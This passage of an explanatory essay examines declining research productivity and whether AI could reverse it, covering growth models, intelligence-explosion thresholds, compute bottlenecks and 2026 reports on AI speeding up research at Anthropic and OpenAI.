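The economist Brad DeLong questioned the use of percentages. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he noted that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. He was not surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers, by his rounded figure, as going from one to two. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen more than a million-fold.

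Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentages suit the whole economy because people usually judge a rise in income relative to what they already earn. They are a less obvious choice for a single technology, and for life expectancy Bloom and colleagues use years gained instead. Huebner's rate would look steady if the number of events grew only as fast as the population. Whether technology also grew by a steady percentage would depend on how much each event improved it.

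Cowen and Southwood accept that research productivity has fallen but think the measured decline is too steep. Many people counted as researchers spend much of their time on teaching and administration. The best opportunities may also be in new fields, such as running social networks, which have no figures from the 1960s for comparison. They add that researchers' wages have not fallen, as one might expect if each achieved so much less. This argument is weaker, because even a small percentage improvement is worth more in a larger economy. Bloom and colleagues also tested whether researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work. With a fairly strong allowance for duplication, research productivity across the whole economy still halves, but every 17 years instead of every 13.

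More recently, Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that researchers still find good ideas, but that these "might just be harder to sell". An invention raises total factor productivity only when businesses use it, so if better products no longer win customers from worse ones, growth per researcher could fall even though researchers are as inventive as before. Bloom and colleagues mention a related possible explanation, that established companies do more research to defend their market position. Neither explanation works well for chips. Transistor density measures what engineers achieved, regardless of what the chips earned, and keeping it growing at the same rate still took 18 times as much research.

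## Whether AI can reverse falling research productivity

Artificial intelligence is one of the inventions that Huebner thought might raise the rate of innovation again. It could do so if the human brain is the obstacle, but it would help much less if worthwhile technology is running out.

Huebner's formula illustrates the second case. If AI had doubled the number of inventive minds in 2024 and the added minds were counted as population, the formula would give about 17 events for that year instead of 23, because in the formula a larger population has already used up more of the available technology. This overstates the exhaustion, because the formula does not account for when the extra minds arrived.

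Even if possible new technologies are running out, AI could help by raising the economic limit, a possibility Huebner does not consider. His canal across the United States, for example, might become worth digging if machines could do the work for a small fraction of today's cost.

*Scientific stagnation* gives another reason for optimism about AI. A genius today is about as clever as one who lived 1,500 years ago, so the record of diminishing returns comes entirely from researchers whose abilities hardly changed. AI may start its own S-curve, which would level off much later, if at all. The burden of knowledge, meaning the growing amount researchers must learn before they can contribute, makes this more plausible. Benjamin Jones estimated that great innovators typically began active research at age 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000. Each person has to repeat that training, but a developer can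 train an AI model once and copy it. The argument is weaker where research is slow for other reasons, such as the time an experiment takes.

### A single rise in research effort

Bloom and colleagues' growth model, $g = \alpha S A^{-\beta}$, shows why a large workforce of AI researchers might speed up progress only for a while. Suppose that AI suddenly multiplies research effort $S$ by ten, after which $S$ stays constant. Technology $A$ has not yet changed, so its growth rate $g$ also rises tenfold, say from 2% to 20% a year. From then on, each 1% improvement in technology lowers the growth rate by about $\beta$%, which gives

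$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1+\beta g_0 t}$$

where $g_0$ is the growth rate just after the rise and $t$ is the number of years since. With the whole-economy value of 3.4 for $\beta$, the denominator after ten years is 1 + 3.4 × 0.2 × 10, or 7.8, and growth is back to 2.6%.

| Years after the rise | Growth, tenfold effort | Growth, unchanged effort | Technology, tenfold effort | Technology, unchanged effort |
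|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 116 | 102 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 1.5% | 155 | 109 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 183 | 116 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 220 | 129 |

Technology ends up permanently about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but most of the gain comes in the first decade. Gordon describes a similar pattern in the computer boom. Research effort would have to double about once a year to keep technology growing at 20% a year.

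The result depends heavily on $\beta$, which Bloom and colleagues estimated from human research. If AI researchers faced a $\beta$ of 1, growth after ten years would still be 6.7%.

### Growth that feeds itself

The outcome changes if better technology itself adds to research effort. Suppose that each 1% improvement in $A$ raises $S$ by $\varphi$%, so that $S = cA^{\varphi}$ for some constant $c$. Then

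$$g = \alpha c\,A^{\varphi-\beta}$$

If $\varphi$ is smaller than $\beta$, growth slows as technology advances, and if they are equal, growth is steady. If $\varphi$ is larger, growth keeps speeding up, and in the model technology becomes infinite within a finite time. This last case is demanding for the whole economy, because each 1% rise in total factor productivity would have to add more than 3.4% to research effort.

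AI software could meet the condition more easily. Let $A$ now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research an AI system can do with a given amount of computing. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $\varphi$ is 1. Additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which economists represent by raising $S$ to a power $\lambda$ of 1 or less. Growth then speeds up if

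$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

The ratio $r$ is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If $r$ is 1.2, doubling cumulative research makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, which supplies more than enough AI researchers for the next doubling, so progress speeds up. If $r$ is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient and progress slows down. An intelligence explosion is a sustained acceleration in which AI systems do the research that makes better AI systems.

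A low $\beta$ alone is not enough. Chips have a low $\beta$ too, but companies kept needing more engineers because denser chips did not take over the engineers' work in proportion to their density. The calculation for AI software assumes that AI can do all the research.

### Estimates for AI research

Evidence on $r$ has been inconclusive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed to date on returns to software research. Erdil and colleagues found that returns might be high enough for explosive growth, but they could not determine from the data whether they were.

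Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. He adapts a model by the growth economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which the tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the rest.

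This sharply limits the gains from partial automation. With Tadepalli's values, if AI can do half of all research tasks, unlimited computing power raises research output to at most about six times what people achieve alone. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Making AI capable of more tasks does not help on its own either, because a fixed stock of chips then has to cover more tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both capability and computing power to increase fast enough.

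Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency, with 1 as the threshold. His estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases it on the length of task that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary all the inputs, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. The figure is near 50% mainly because published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

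In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built from benchmark scores, and calculate that a one-point gain must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual effect at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. They say the effect has been growing, so it could reach the threshold soon. These reports are weak evidence, and the gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty.

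Both papers cite Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity, the difficulty that AI has to overcome, and neither relies on Huebner's stronger claim that innovation has a limit. AI developers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. If each important experiment occupies a data centre for a month, ten times as many of these systems could propose ten times as many experiments, but they couldn't run any more of them without more data centres.

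Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. Using their baseline model, they estimated that it can do so easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. Using a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, they estimated that labour can replace almost no computing power, so extra labour would achieve little without more chips. Their data were limited, and the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

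Tadepalli's 49% estimate excludes this problem because his model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers. If large experiments are essential, the probability of an explosion with a fixed stock of chips should be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, including a shortage of good data and AI's lack of "taste", or judgment about which research is worth doing. A growing AI industry can buy more chips, which could ease some of these bottlenecks, but building data centres takes longer than copying software.

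### The acceleration measured in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with the company's internal data for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

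The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

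A doubled pace could also be a temporary boost from increased research effort, as in the worked example above. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If 26% were the share of tasks that AI could do, Tadepalli's formula would cap research output at 2.2 times the human level. The comparison is only rough, because Claude worked under human supervision and partly rated its own contribution. But it suggests that partial automation could double the pace without a self-sustaining loop. Further acceleration would require AI to take over more of the work.

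OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, reported on its own agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Research task given to an agent | Completed without human help | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% (October) | 23% (March) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% (October) | 13% (March) |
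| Monitoring training runs | 79% (August–October) | – |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% (August–October) | – |

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not show that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. The agents' judgment remains a weakness. OpenAI staff complained of "AI slop", and when they discussed ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited those ideas to people. For the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce important insights about training.

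None of these figures measures research productivity. Bloom and colleagues' measure depends on research spending, which includes spending on AI agents. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. This is the price customers would pay, which is probably more than the agents cost OpenAI. At that price, the agents count as several additional researchers. If research spending more than doubles while progress doubles, research productivity has fallen, even though each human researcher achieves more. AI would reverse the decline by this measure only if it made a given improvement cheaper to find.

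### What Huebner's index would count

Huebner's index would record little of this. He told Smart that it does not matter to him whether a person or a machine makes a discovery, though the index counts only those that historians consider important. Historians might list a major new AI model, but not thousands of successful two-hour tasks or a faster rise in benchmark scores. Developments that result from these could enter the index later as individual events.

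Mathematics is a clearer case, because Bunch and Hellemans's chronology covers science as well as technology and Huebner cites Newton's calculus as an example of innovation. A proof of a famous conjecture would probably count as an innovation too. The Rundown AI reports that on October 6, 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A historian might list only one or two of the remaining results, or treat the whole release as a single event. The count would then be about the same whether AI had solved ten problems or a hundred.

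AI would need to add about two recognised important developments a week to restore the rate of 1873. With the 2024 population, that rate of 16.2 per billion people means about 128 developments a year, compared with the 23 that Huebner's formula gives. Returning to the 2004 rate would take about 43 a year, which seems much more attainable if AI speeds up research in many fields. Historians would need some years to judge which developments were important, so the index could not show a reversal promptly.

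### From faster research to economic growth

Faster research raises living standards only when people use the results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its impact. Their main example is drug development, where AI may find promising drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Bloom and colleagues measure drug research by counting approved drugs, so slow trials would limit AI's effect on their measure. Kapoor and colleagues think that institutions can remove some of these delays, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

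They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, on which AI has improved rapidly, and tasks that require judgment. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. METR's result comes mostly from well-defined tasks, so it may not extend to open-ended research. The gap matters less in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof, though someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving.

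Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, has been on both sides of the wider debate. In 2018 he co-wrote an essay arguing that science was producing less for the money and effort spent on it. In 2026 he said in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* that it was "day 120" of a singularity that had started on January 1. Stripe repeated the claim in an August letter to investors, which Axios obtained and TechSpot (2026) quotes: "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Collison was more cautious in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*, where he saw "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on early 2026 in this way.

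Stripe's evidence was a large increase in the number of companies being started. That could be an early sign of faster economic growth, but it does not measure scientific progress and falls well short of technological change too fast to predict or control. Collison's two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because entrepreneurs can use AI to start companies more easily even while each scientific advance takes more researchers than the last.
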